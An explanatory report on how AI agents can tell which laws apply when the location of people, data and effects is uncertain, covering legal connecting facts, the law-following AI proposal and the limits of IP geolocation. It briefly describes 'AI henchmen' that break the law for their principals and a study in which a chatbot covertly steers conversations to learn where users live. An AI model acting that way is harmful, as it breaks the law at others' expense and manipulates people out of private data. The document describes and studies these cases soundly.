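# Uncertain locations and an AI agent's knowledge of which laws apply

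## Why does location decide which laws an agent must follow?

Many laws apply to an act because of where a person, a business or a piece of data is, or where the act causes harm. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or moving data, with little human direction at each step. It usually acts over the internet or the telephone network and often cannot reliably find out where the people it deals with are, so it may not know which laws apply to what it is about to do.

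An AI voice agent running on servers in Ohio dials a number with a Texas area code, talks to the woman who answers and records the call. Ohio and Texas both allow one party to a call to record it without telling the others, but California generally requires the consent of everyone on the line. Americans keep their mobile numbers when they move or travel, so the woman may be in Sacramento, and the agent couldn't tell from her number.

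Four locations matter here, and they may differ. The servers are in Ohio. The user, for whom the agent places the call, might be a furniture shop in New York. The counterparty, the person the agent deals with, is in Texas or California or somewhere else. The recording may also contain information about people who weren't on the call. If the woman mentions that her brother in Munich has just had surgery, the shop now holds health data about him. He is a data subject, the person a piece of personal data is about, and his location is the fourth. The harm that a law aims to prevent can occur in any of these places.

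The shop knows where it is and can ask its supplier where the servers are, but it can only infer where the woman is. The agent would have the same problem online, because an internet address gives only an estimate of location, and a virtual private network (VPN) hides even that by passing traffic through its own server.

The shop could ask everyone for consent, so that it wouldn't need to know whether someone is in California. For a recording, that takes one sentence at the start of the call. Applying the most demanding law to everyone is far more burdensome with other rules, and it is impossible where two places' rules contradict each other.

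### Connecting facts

A connecting fact (or "connecting factor") ties an act to a place's law. Different laws use different connecting facts, even within a single state. Lothar Determann, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, gives several Californian examples in *GPSolo* (2025), an American Bar Association magazine. The state's wiretap statute covers communications sent from or received in California, so it can bind a person who has never been there. A neighbouring section of the same code, on tracking devices, binds only a person or entity "in this state", so the connecting fact is the actor's presence. Under the California Online Privacy Protection Act, the connecting fact is the consumer's residence. A commercial website must post a privacy policy if it collects personal information about consumers who live in California, wherever the operator is.

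Tax also often depends on a place of business, and Determann warns that a company that appoints a dependent agent abroad can acquire a taxable presence there even if it sells only through a website. Antitrust and consumer protection laws often apply to conduct abroad because of the harm it does at home. Courts and commentators hold that the effect at home should be substantial, but Determann thinks this condition doesn't set a clear limit in practice.

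So an agent cannot assume that a person lives where she currently is. A Texan visiting Los Angeles is within the wiretap statute's territory when she picks up the phone, but she is not a California resident under the privacy policy rule. The reverse is true of a Californian on holiday in Dallas. An agent could know exactly where someone's phone is and still not know where she lives.

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives residents rights over their personal information, can require a business to know several facts about location. The act exempts a business only if all of the commercial conduct takes place outside California. The business must have collected the information while the consumer was out of the state, no part of the sale may have occurred in California, and the business may not sell any personal information it collected while the consumer was there. To rely on the exemption,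 a seller needs a record of where each consumer was each time it collected their information. Determann's *GPSolo* article concludes that a company anywhere is fully subject to the act once its website is available in California, because the site will inevitably collect Californians' internet addresses, which the act counts as personal information. This conclusion is slightly too broad because the act's size thresholds exclude many small firms, but the reasoning holds for large companies.

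### Ignorance of the law and ignorance of a fact

The furniture shop could make an unlawful recording because it does not know the law or because it does not know a fact that determines which law applies. In the first case, it knows that the woman is in Sacramento but has never heard that California requires everyone's consent. In the second, its lawyers have studied the California statute and its agent asks for consent on every call it believes to be Californian, but the agent mistakes this call for a Texan one.

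Courts seldom excuse ignorance of the law. They excuse ignorance of a fact more often, mainly because of how legislatures define offences. Most legal duties involve some mental state. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) quotes the standard formula from the Model Penal Code, from which many US states have borrowed: a person must have acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently "with respect to each material element" of the offence. These elements are mostly facts. A traveller who takes a stranger's suitcase believing it is her own does not knowingly take another person's property, so she is not a thief. If she knows whose suitcase it is but believes the law lets anyone take unattended luggage, she has the state of mind that theft requires, and her mistake about the law ordinarily does not excuse her.

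There is also a practical reason. Governments publish their laws, and the text is the same for everybody, so anyone can look it up in advance. Excusing people who had not looked would reward them for not looking. But nobody publishes where a particular stranger is at a given time, so that can't be looked up in the same way.

The excuse is less dependable for location, though, than for the suitcase. The Model Penal Code excludes from its "material elements" any fact that relates only to jurisdiction. If a legislature writes "in this state" into an offence only to mark the limits of its own power, a defendant's honest belief that he was dealing with someone in Texas may be irrelevant. But if the place is part of the wrong itself, as with knowingly entering a restricted site, the same kind of mistake can be a full defence. Civil statutes often require no mental element, and then neither sort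 of ignorance is a defence.

AI agents are becoming less likely to be ignorant of the law, but they can still be ignorant of a person's location. O'Keefe and colleagues cite LegalBench, a 2023 test of legal reasoning, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, while language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Those scores are old, and current systems are much stronger. It is getting hard to believe that a capable agent could not have found out what California requires. But even perfect recall of the Penal Code would not help the agent determine where the woman is.

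### Four levels of demand

Laws differ in how much liability depends on what a person knew or tried to find out. Most use one of four standards. The table applies each standard to the recorded call, assuming the woman was in California and treating California's recording rule as if it used that standard.

| Level | Condition for liability | The recorded call |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Awareness of the fact itself | The shop is liable only if it knew she was in California, for instance because she said so |
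| Reason to know | Possession of information from which a reasonable actor would have inferred the fact | The shop is liable if its order file showed a current Sacramento address for her |
| Reasonable inquiry | Failure to make the effort to find out that a careful actor would have made in the circumstances | The shop is liable if a careful caller would have asked where she was and the agent did not ask |
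| Strict liability | The fact is true, whatever the actor knew and however careful it was | The shop is liable, and the Texas area code is no defence |

A separate problem is whose awareness counts when software places the call. It could be the user's, the deployer's (the firm that puts the agent to work), or in some sense the agent's own.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, distinguishes "reason to know" from "should know". An actor with reason to know already holds information that points to the fact and must draw the obvious inference, but has no duty to look for more. "Should know" presupposes a duty to find out, as a reasonable-inquiry rule does. One weakness of a reason-to-know rule is that a shop can benefit from deleting its customers' addresses, because it then has less information from which it could be expected to infer anything.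 A duty of reasonable inquiry removes most of that advantage but leads to arguments over what a careful caller would have done.

Criminal codes also use recklessness, the conscious disregard of a risk. A shop might be reckless if it knew that one in ten of its Texas numbers reached people in California and still recorded every call without asking.

Small changes in wording move a duty between levels. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, 2025), in its preprint version, offers sample duties that policymakers might impose on people who build or use AI agents. One makes anyone who deploys an agent strictly liable if the agent does not follow the law. Another applies only to a person who "knowingly uses" such an agent, and a third requires developers to take reasonable care. A deployer who had tested its agent thoroughly, but whose agent still recorded the woman unlawfully, could be liable under the first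 duty and would have a good defense under the other two if they applied to it.

### The law-following AI proposal

All of this would matter to the shop even if the agent were a simple dialling machine. It also matters to the agent's design because O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their principals (the people they act for) order them to. They call such agents law-following AIs and contrast them with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to a principal and break the law whenever doing so serves the principal's interests.

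The proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents by treating them as "legal actors", a term it introduces for entities that bear duties and need not have any rights. An agent could then violate a law without being a legal person. The priority of law over instructions comes from the ordinary law of agency, under which a human agent must obey only lawful instructions. The proposal also calls for designing agents with a general disposition to comply with the law, which they would apply by reading statutes and cases themselves, rather than a short list of hard-coded commands. Liability after the fact would enforce part of this. In high-stakes settings, above all in government, the proposal would also require evidence before deployment that an agent follows the law.

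The authors limit the claim to agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They think obeying the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law matters much more than obeying niche rules, and they are unsure when private users should face the requirement. In the preprint, they held that a law-following agent should sometimes be able to take an action that it judges may be illegal. In the published version, they say only that they are open to this.

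A duty to refuse illegal actions presupposes that the agent knows which laws apply. Before the voice agent starts recording, it has to work out what each candidate law forbids and which of them govern this call, which depends on a connecting fact, here the woman's location. If the agent wrongly places her in Texas and records without her consent, it breaks California law. If it wrongly places her in California and refuses to record without her consent, it disobeys a lawful instruction, which the authors would also count as a failure because they want agents to be loyal within the law.

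O'Keefe and colleagues list finding the applicable laws among the core tasks of such an agent, together with reasoning about them, tracking changes and consulting lawyers in hard cases. But their evidence that agents will manage these tasks concerns skill with legal texts, and the doubt they discuss is about what the law means. They consider letting an agent rely on its own legal judgement, but find it more appealing for the agent to act on a prediction of what a court would decide. They compare this to the "Erie guess", in which a US federal court that must apply state law predicts how the state's highest court would rule. A federal court making that guess has already settled which state's law it is applying. In the case of the recorded call, even if the agent could predict perfectly how courts would interpret Texas law and California law, it would still not know which state's law applies.

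The article says little about multiple jurisdictions. It mentions that the ability to operate across jurisdictional lines is one of the things that would make henchmen effective criminals. A footnote to two fictional scenarios assumes, for ease of analysis, that all the relevant acts fall within the jurisdiction of the United States. That assumption would not settle which state's law applies to the recorded call, because Ohio, Texas and California are all in the United States. The article closes with ten research questions, including which laws an agent should follow, how it should judge whether an action is likely to be illegal and how rigorously it should comply. Neither these nor the thirteen questions in the preprint cover how an agent should choose between jurisdictions or what it should do when it cannot establish a location. The article's stated aim is to start a conversation, so this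 gap is better read as unfinished work than as a mistake.

Businesses have had the same problem for decades, and they manage it largely by considering how likely enforcement is. Determann advises internet companies to assume that laws around the world govern their websites, and to concentrate on the places they target or where they have staff, assets or many customers, because enforcement is more likely there. He notes that even when a California privacy law applies to an out-of-state company, the state's courts have power over the company only if it has targeted consumers in California.

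An agent built to O'Keefe and colleagues' design could not rely much on that reasoning, because they describe a henchman as an agent that obeys a law only where someone is likely to enforce it. They allow for some legal risk, which might cover an honest wrong guess about where a person is. But they allow it because it can be hard to predict how a law will apply to "a given fact pattern", and an agent that cannot locate the woman on the line is uncertain about the facts themselves.

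## Why can an agent often not tell where people, data and effects are?

Suppose the woman with the Texas number visits the furniture shop's website instead of answering its call. Her phone or computer connects from an internet protocol (IP) address, a number used to send replies back to her. This address is often the best clue a website has to a visitor's location, although it doesn't contain a place. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, says in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Utah's consumer protection regulators that over 95% of visitors to its free sites have no account. For those visitors, Aylo receives an IP address and a little other technical information, and an outside firm estimates where the address is.

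### How IP geolocation works

A geolocation firm can start with the five regional registries that hand out blocks of IP addresses to internet providers, companies and universities. The registries publish a record of who holds each block. The record usually includes a country, but this may be the country of the holder's office, and the holder's customers can be somewhere else. In *Geoflaw*, Gasser and Beverly (2026) add that registry records can be inaccurate, coarse and contradictory.

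An operator can improve on its registry record by publishing a geofeed, a text file in which each line gives a block of addresses and the country, region and city where the operator uses it. Gasser and Beverly collected these files every week for three months. By November 2026 there were more than 5,000 files, covering 1.6 million blocks. Each week between 12% and 20% of the links to the files failed, and about one file in five broke the format rules, most often with an invalid region. Some files also contradicted each other, including two that listed the same block in different cities, Sydney and Singapore.

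Serious contradictions affected only about 3,800 blocks, or 0.2% of the total. A bigger weakness is that operators write their own geofeeds, and a firm that copies one may not check it. The standard lets operators sign their files cryptographically, but Gasser and Beverly found no signed files. Desai, Yu and Thottungal Valapu (2025), in *Geofeed Adoption and Authentication*, judged that the signing method in an earlier version of the standard lacked key security features. Even a perfect signature would prove only who wrote the file, not that the locations in it are true.

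Latency measurements provide an independent check on a device's location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a computer in a known place sends a message to an address and gets a reply after *t* milliseconds, the signal has travelled both ways, so the device at that address is at most 100 × *t* km away. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km. Each measurement from a different place gives a circle on the map, and the device must be where all the circles overlap. In an example from *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018), a machine within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark must be roughly in Belgium.

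A reply can be slow because cables take detours or busy routers delay messages, so a slow reply is very weak evidence that a device is far away. A fast reply does prove that the device is near. Latency is therefore much more useful for disproving a claimed location than for finding the true one.

Commercial databases combine all of these sources with data on how networks route traffic. Marques and Gasser (2026) explain in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* that the firms that run them usually group neighbouring addresses into blocks and give each block one location. The four databases they studied issue updates at intervals from a day to a month. When the shop's agent looks up the woman's address, it gets the location on file for her whole block at the last update, not a measurement of where her phone is.

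### How accurate the databases are

In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) tested four widely used databases on 37,302 observations from 175 countries. They knew the true locations because the connections belonged either to volunteers who host small measuring devices for the RIPE Atlas network or to schools whose coordinates a UNICEF project records. Marques and Gasser instead used six months of RIPE Atlas latency measurements to check whether each database's answer was physically possible. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested databases on "looking glass" servers, which network operators run so that outsiders can examine their connections. The ranges in the table run from the best database to the worst.

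| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong country | Under 1% of observations | Nabi and colleagues |
| Country physically possible, older address format (IPv4) | 93.6–98.7% of addresses | Marques and Gasser |
| Country physically possible, newer address format (IPv6) | 80.7–89.0% of addresses | Marques and Gasser |
| Median error, fixed lines | 3–16 km | Nabi and colleagues |
| Median error, mobile networks | 179–207 km | Nabi and colleagues |
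| More than 100 km off | Americas 8–22%, Europe 9–20%, Asia 53–61%, Africa 66–72% | Nabi and colleagues |
| Right city | 78.3% for the best database | *Through the Looking Glass* |

The two sets of country figures describe different addresses, so they don't necessarily conflict. Marques and Gasser's sample included many routers and servers, which are harder to locate than homes, and a "possible" country may still be the wrong one. Both work at IPinfo, whose database came first in their ranking, but anyone can repeat the test because the RIPE Atlas measurements are public. Nabi and colleagues have no such interest, but their figure of under 1% is probably too favourable for an agent dealing with the general public. To exclude VPNs and shared connections, they removed every address that appeared at more than one site, and those addresses are the most likely to mislead.

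The law that applies to the recorded call depends on the US state, and none of these studies reports how often a database gives the wrong state. The closest available measure is the share of locations that are more than 100 km off. An error of that size can easily cross a state line in New Jersey but seldom does in central Texas. Nabi and colleagues advise researchers not to make claims more specific than the country for mobile addresses. Most of their mobile data comes from schools in poorer countries, so the size of the error may be different for an American phone. However, they cite earlier work in three US cities that also found good results on fixed lines and poor ones on mobile networks.

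An agent can't solve this by buying a commercial database or by trusting a database's own estimate of its accuracy. When Nabi and colleagues replaced IP2Location's free database with its commercial one, the median error fell from 19 km to 17 km overall but stayed at 186 km on mobile networks. MaxMind supplies an "accuracy radius" with each location. The true location lay outside that radius in 51% of cases, and in the worst tenth the error was at least ten times the radius.

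### Errors that nobody intends

Mobile networks are a large source of unintentional location errors. A phone often has no public IP address of its own. Its carrier sends many subscribers' traffic through a gateway, and they share the gateway's addresses even if they are far apart. About 70% of the blocks of mobile addresses that Nabi and colleagues examined contained devices more than 100 km from each other. All four databases did about equally badly on mobile networks but differed severalfold on fixed lines, so the cause is probably the way carriers assign addresses. Roaming adds to the problem because a phone abroad usually sends its data through its home carrier, so a Texan in Munich can appear to be in Texas.

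Outsiders also can't easily tell when people are sharing an IP address. Operators rarely disclose it, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026), and heavy traffic may come from one automated crawler instead of thousands of people. The paper's method looks for the smooth daily rise and fall in traffic that a large crowd produces. This requires a lot of traffic from each address over time, so a furniture shop that gets three visits from an address can't use it.

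Company networks have a similar effect. Many employers have staff connect through a company VPN for security, and some of those VPNs carry all of an employee's web traffic. Someone who works from home in Sacramento for a firm in Dallas may appear to be in Dallas when she browses on her work laptop.

Satellite links can make a user appear to be in the wrong country. SpaceX's Starlink has over 13.6 million users in more than 174 countries and territories, but their traffic joins the public internet at only about 65 exit points. Singla, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *StarLoc*, compared those exits with Starlink's geofeed, its published list of IP address locations. Outside the United States, Canada and Australia, 213 of 221 countries and territories had a single city label for all their IPv6 addresses, usually the capital or largest city. The labelled city was a median of 540 km from the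 exit. Users in Zimbabwe at first reached the internet through Frankfurt.

For satellite internet users, the operator's own location file can be better evidence than latency. Starlink moved the exit point for some Pacific island address blocks to Sydney, but its file still listed them in the islands' capitals. A database that relied on latency alone would put the islanders in Australia. Two of the databases that Nabi and colleagues tested made a worse mistake, placing 167 satellite observations from Fiji in the United States.

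A ship's legal location can change while its internet exit stays the same. Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan (2026), in *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships*, took measurements from passenger cabins on two voyages. The ships' Starlink terminals reported a country code that changed exactly when the ship crossed the 12-nautical-mile limit of a country's territorial sea. But *Utopia of the Seas* used the Miami exit throughout its trip, in American, Bahamian and international waters. *Silver Muse*, in the Adriatic, switched from the Sofia exit to the Milan one about an hour after it had tied up in Bari, with no change in position or jurisdiction. The ship's equipment reported the right country throughout, but a website would have received only an address from a pool tied to the exit.

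### Relays, VPNs and residential proxies

Other errors come from tools that people use to hide their IP addresses, though many of them don't care about hiding their location. Apple's iCloud Private Relay sends web traffic through two separate servers, so that no single company can see both who the user is and which site she is visiting. By default the site still receives an address that matches her approximate region, but she can choose one that matches only her country and time zone. An agent can usually still infer the right country from such an address, but it may not be able to infer the state, which it needs for the recorded call.

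A VPN can hide a user's country too. A database may correctly locate the VPN's server, but that doesn't reveal where the user is. The address also doesn't show why someone is using a VPN. Some people want to appear to be elsewhere, for instance to watch a film that isn't available at home. Others want to protect themselves on public Wi-Fi, shield a confidential source or get around a censor.

Aylo alleges that websites can't reliably detect VPNs because providers run thousands of servers and keep changing their addresses, and nobody maintains a complete list. Aylo is a party to a lawsuit and benefits if detection looks impossible. Sites do recognise many commercial VPN addresses. Recognising one shows that the apparent location is unreliable, but the site still has to find the real one.

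Residential proxies are harder to recognise. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) describes how these services send a customer's traffic out through a device on an ordinary home connection. The paper concerns cases where the proxy software is malware, so the device's owner may not know that strangers are using it. The customer is deliberately hiding their location, and the address really does belong to a household in, say, Dallas. Timing can sometimes reveal the proxy, because a website's basic connection ends there while the encrypted one continues to the customer's own machine and so takes longer to set up. But the delay doesn't identify the customer's state or country.

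### Where VPN servers really are

Weinberg and colleagues wanted VPN servers in many countries for research on censorship, but they doubted the locations the providers advertised. They tested 2,269 servers from seven providers, which together claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. Most of the servers did not respond to direct latency tests, so the researchers timed connections from a computer in Frankfurt, through each server, to machines in known places, and subtracted the time between Frankfurt and the server. They first used a few machines on every continent to find the server's continent, then 25 more there to narrow down the area.

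The claimed country was credible for 989 servers, uncertain for 642 and false for 638. In 401 of the false cases, the server wasn't on the same continent as the claimed country. Claims about countries where it is hard to rent a server were almost always false. Weinberg told Carnegie Mellon University that the reason was probably that it is cheaper to keep many servers in one place than to spread them across many places.

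The five location databases in the study agreed with the providers' claims more often than the measurements did. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that the providers had influenced the databases but had no hard evidence. *ICLab* (2019), a paper on a censorship-monitoring project, reached a similar result with a simpler test. The project's VPN services advertised servers in 216 countries between them, and the test confirmed 55 of those countries. The test was strict and, according to the paper, may have rejected some servers that were in the advertised country.

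*Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, a study by Dowling, Martins and Donnini that IPinfo updated in April 2026, examined more than 150,000 exit addresses from 20 VPN services and found that the practice continues. Seventeen of the services had some traffic leaving from a different country than the one they claimed. Mullvad, IVPN and Windscribe had no mismatches. Thirty-eight countries were on at least one provider's list, but none of the measured exit addresses were in them.

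IPinfo sells a database based on latency, so it gains from showing that its competitors' data is wrong. But a reader can check some of its results with arithmetic. NordVPN's "Bahamas" server replied to a probe in Miami in 0.27 milliseconds, so it must be within 27 km of that probe. The nearest Bahamian island is about 80 km from Miami. A provider may have good reasons to use a "virtual location" like this, such as avoiding a country where the police might seize its equipment. Dowling and colleagues object mainly when the provider doesn't disclose it.

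Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido, researchers who don't sell location data, checked VPN services' location claims in *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026). In March and April 2025 they collected 221 exit addresses from four services in 14 countries, and 48 failed the check. Half failed a comparison with IPinfo's database, and the other half failed a test that required a reply within a millisecond to a probe in the same city. A server can fail the second test because its route is slow, so not all 48 failures are necessarily false claims. Servers are easy to rent in most of the 14 countries, so the result can't show whether claims about the Bahamas or Somalia have become more honest since 2018.

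The server's true location hardly matters to the shop. If the woman in Sacramento selects "Bahamas" and her traffic leaves from Miami, the agent would be wrong to place her in either the Bahamas or Florida. These studies are more useful for showing that an operator can get a false location into the databases by publishing it. An agent that consults three databases may therefore find the same false location in all three.

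### What the agent sees, and what others see of the agent

An IP lookup works only if the other side connects to the agent, which often doesn't happen. If the shop's agent emails a customer at a Gmail address, it can't tell where she reads the message, and her reply arrives from Google's servers. Phone numbers have the weakness shown in the recorded call example, and internet telephone companies also rent numbers to people who have never been to the area. If the agent buys fabric from an online storefront, looking up the storefront's IP address usually leads to a hosting company. The seller may be a family firm in Portugal that uses a Canadian sales platform running on American machines.

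When two agents deal with each other, each may have even less evidence of where the other's user is. A buyer's agent might run in a data centre in Virginia while the buyer is in Quebec. Websites can now treat a data centre's IP address as a warning that the user may be elsewhere, because ordinary people don't browse from data centres. That warning will become less useful as more people shop through agents.

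The agent's own address misleads the other side in the same way. A website that looks up the shop's agent finds a visitor in Ohio. If the agent is working for someone in Munich, the site may still quote American prices and leave out the privacy notice it shows to Europeans. The agent is then reading terms meant for a different customer, and it may accept them on its user's behalf. This error is easier to correct than most if the agent has its user's location and the site lets the agent state it.

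### Servers in many places

Content delivery networks keep copies of a website on machines around the world and serve each visitor from one of them. Some networks announce a single address from many places, a technique called anycast. Marques and Gasser had to exclude anycast addresses because no single location could be right for them. They identified these addresses by latency, which limits how far an address can be from a probe and so defines a circle around that probe. If two probes' circles for the same address don't overlap, the address must be in at least two places.

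Even without anycast, where a website is served from can depend on the visitor's connection. Singh and colleagues loaded 1,000 websites in each of the 14 countries through four VPN services at once, 25 times over three weeks. Within a country, the choice of VPN changed which addresses responded and which countries they appeared to be in, but it changed the organisations behind them much less. An agent can therefore often establish whose machine it is dealing with. But if a lookup places that machine in Ireland, the result may hold only for the agent's own connection, and another visitor may reach a copy in Brazil.

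If a law governs where data is stored, compliance depends on the machine's location, which takes work to establish. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) looked for servers in countries whose data protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. It required at least three pieces of evidence for each server, including a location estimate, a speed-of-light check and measurements from probes in the same country. It still warns that some of its findings may be wrong.

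A cloud customer can more easily know where its data is, because it can choose a region such as Frankfurt in its contract. That choice normally determines where the main copy of a file is stored, but it may not cover backups or support staff who can open the file from another country. It also doesn't show where the people described in the file are. The shop could keep its recording of the woman in Frankfurt while she is in Sacramento.

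### Intermediaries and people who never connect

Sometimes another business knows a location that the agent doesn't. A marketplace may have checked a seller's identity and address but show buyers only a trading name, and the parcel may come from the marketplace's own warehouse. A payment processor may hold the cardholder's billing address but send the shop only a confirmation of payment. A reseller knows who its customers are but has a commercial reason not to tell its supplier, who might otherwise sell to them directly.

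The obstacle here is how businesses divide information among themselves, so better measurement would not remove it. Requesting the data might solve the problem, but the agent could still receive the wrong fact. A billing address, for example, shows where the bank sends letters, but the cardholder may have been in another state for months.

The woman's brother in Munich is harder to locate than any customer. He never contacted the shop, so there is no IP address, phone number or payment to look up. If his sister hadn't mentioned Munich, the transcript would contain health data about him but no indication of where he was.

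Datasets contain many people like him. Suppose the shop buys a list of 10,000 contacts from a trade fair organiser and asks its agent to write to all of them. The list might have names and email addresses but no countries. If it includes postal addresses, some may have been entered wrongly and others may be out of date.

The location recorded for an IP address can also go out of date. Starlink changed the location labels of its IPv4 blocks 944 times between January 2024 and October 2026, according to Singla and colleagues. If an agent analyses a two-year-old visitor log with today's database, it may get a block's current country instead of the one the block served at the time of the visit. The agent would need an archived copy of the database from that date.

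### Effects that come later or elsewhere

The woman and her brother are each in some definite place when the agent acts, even if the agent can't find out where. But some connecting facts don't exist yet. Suppose the agent emails the call transcript to the shop's accountant in New Jersey, who forwards it a week later to a bookkeeping firm in Manila. The brother's health data is now in the Philippines, but the agent couldn't have discovered that transfer when it sent the file, because it hadn't happened yet.

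Goods move on in the same way. The agent might sell forty lamps to a dealer in Buffalo, who resells a dozen of them across the border in Ontario. If one of those catches fire, it harms someone in Canada whom the shop has never heard of. Online publication can spread effects even more widely. If the agent posts a false claim about a competitor's sofas, the competitor may lose customers wherever people read it, for as long as it stays up.

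Better geolocation would not help with any of these, because the agent would have to predict what other people will do. Sometimes it can do this reasonably well. A dealer in Buffalo who advertises delivery to Toronto will probably resell some of the lamps in Canada, and the agent could find that offer on the dealer's website before the sale. Someone who orders one lamp for her own flat in Buffalo will probably keep it there.

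## How much can the remaining clues reveal, and what does asking cost?

An agent that can't rely on an IP address may have other evidence. If the woman with the Texas number orders a lamp on the furniture shop's website, her browser reports its time zone and preferred language, her card number identifies the issuing bank's country, and she types in a delivery address. The agent can also ask her where she is. These clues are evidence of different facts, so an accurate clue can still be irrelevant to the law in question.

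| Clue | What it shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time zone | The zone set on the device, which a phone usually updates as it travels and a VPN normally leaves alone | One zone covers many states; users can change it; some privacy browsers report the same zone for everyone |
| Language | The language the user prefers to read | Migrants and travellers keep their own language; English and Spanish are common in dozens of countries |
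| Currency | The currency in which the user wants to see prices | It is the same in all 50 US states and in much of Europe |
| Payment card country | The country of the bank that issued the card | It doesn't show the state; people keep old cards after they move abroad |
| Delivery address | Where the goods are going | The buyer may be sending a gift or using a forwarding service; downloads have no delivery address |
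| Account history | Where the user has usually been | It goes out of date, and many visitors have no account |
| Device positioning | Where the device is now, often to within metres, from satellites, Wi-Fi and phone masts | The user can refuse permission or fake the position; it doesn't show where she lives |
| The user's own statement | Whatever the agent asks about, including residence | She may lie, misunderstand or not know |

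Most of these clues are better at ruling out distant places than at choosing between neighbouring ones. A 2026 Utah law, which a federal judge has blocked for now, would make adult websites check the age of anyone physically in the state, even if a VPN makes them appear to be elsewhere. As Biometric Update reported in *Utah's VPN age check provision blocked over strict geolocation standard*, the state's lawyers argued that a site could compare a visitor's time zone, language, currency and account history. Judge David Barlow accepted that this would narrow the possibilities, because someone in Utah is unlikely to have a device set to Indian time, Hindi and rupees. But a visitor in Denver normally has the same time zone, language and currency as one in Salt Lake City.

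Similarly, if the woman's browser was set to Pacific time but her IP address pointed to Dallas, the shop's agent would have good reason to doubt that she was in Dallas. But it still couldn't tell whether she was in California, Nevada or Washington State.

Device positioning could settle that, but a website has to ask the browser for permission to use it, and a voice agent on an ordinary phone call can't request it. Aylo concedes in its complaint against Utah that GPS, Wi-Fi and phone-mast data may improve accuracy, but argues that users can manipulate that data too.

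Asking has an advantage over every automatic clue because the agent can ask about the exact connecting fact. The right question is "Are you in California right now?" for the state's wiretap statute and "Do you live in California?" for its privacy policy rule. Whatever legal weight the answer has, its reliability depends on what the person expects it to lead to. Someone who expects a website to block her if she answers "Utah" has a reason to lie, but a customer has little reason to lie if her answer only decides which privacy notice she sees.

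### Inferring location from writing and photographs

A person's writing can reveal a location they never state. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a Reddit user complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. The researchers gave nine language models the comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and asked for each author's location, age, income and other attributes. GPT-4 got 86.2% of the locations right. After a commercial tool removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got about 55% right.

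They also simulated a chatbot that steers a conversation to learn where someone lives. One copy of GPT-4 played the chatbot, and another played the people it talked to and was told not to reveal their details. The chatbot worked out the location in 60.3% of 224 conversations.

An agent would probably do less well with ordinary customers than the models did in this test. Staab and colleagues took comments from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and scored the models only where a human reader had been fairly certain of the answer. They also treated that reader's judgement as the correct location, although the Reddit user had not confirmed it.

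Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better evidence of where people lived because participants reported it themselves. The 1,057 participants, in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, also donated their complete ChatGPT histories. The researchers removed messages describing the participants' own demographics, then asked Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, to infer each person's country. It scored 0.86 out of a possible 1 on weighted F1, which combines how often the guesses for a country are right with how many of its people the model identifies. The paper is unclear about whether place names were still in the text, so some of the answers may have been easy.

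Most of the information about country was already in the first 5% of a history. The donors had sent roughly a thousand messages each on average, so 5% is about fifty messages, which is more than most people send a furniture shop.

Customers also send photographs, for instance of a chair that arrived with a broken leg. Deng, Zhou and Jia (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, tested how well ten models could locate photographs and found that success depended mainly on urban, outdoor, street-level scenes and recognisable landmarks. A photograph of a chair leg on a carpet has none of these. The file may include GPS coordinates, but many apps remove them before sending.

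Even with street scenes, accuracy falls quickly as the question becomes more specific. On OSV-5M, a large set of street-view images, the reference method identified the right country for 68.0% of images, the right region for 39.4% and the right city for 5.9%. *Pinpoint* (2026) presents a system built for this task and reports that it beats the best earlier method by 1.9 to 4.1 percentage points at these three levels. Region is the level that matters for the recorded call because it corresponds to a US state.

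General-purpose models locate images from some parts of the world much more accurately than others. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on two tasks: choosing the right country from four neighbours, using images without easy clues such as flags, and finding the exact place, often down to the street. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 56.32% overall. On the second task, models scored up to 42.7% higher on images from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, than on images from the Chinese site Bilibili. Web search helped when an image contained plenty to look up, but it lowered GPT-4o's score on the country task by 13.2%. Newer models probably do better, though the regional gap may remain if their training data has the same bias.

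In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy using a threshold from California's privacy act, which gives extra protection to data from a device that can place a person within a radius of 1,850 feet (about 560 metres). They took 500 iPhone photographs around six Californian cities and asked models for an address. On average, the reasoning models' first guess fell within that distance 11.61% of the time, and GPT-5 reached 22.03% with three guesses. This is alarming for someone trying to protect their home address, but it doesn't show that a model can tell California from Texas, because a model that always guessed California would have been right about the state every time.

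### A worked example of combining clues

In this invented example, a website has 100,000 visitors, and 1% of them are in region U, where the law requires something that other places don't. VPNs hide the locations of 20% of the visitors in U and 10% of the others.

| | In U | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All visitors | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Use a VPN | 200 | 9,900 |
| Use a VPN and have U's time zone | 180 | 495 |

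The probability that a VPN user is in U is

(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.002 / 0.101,

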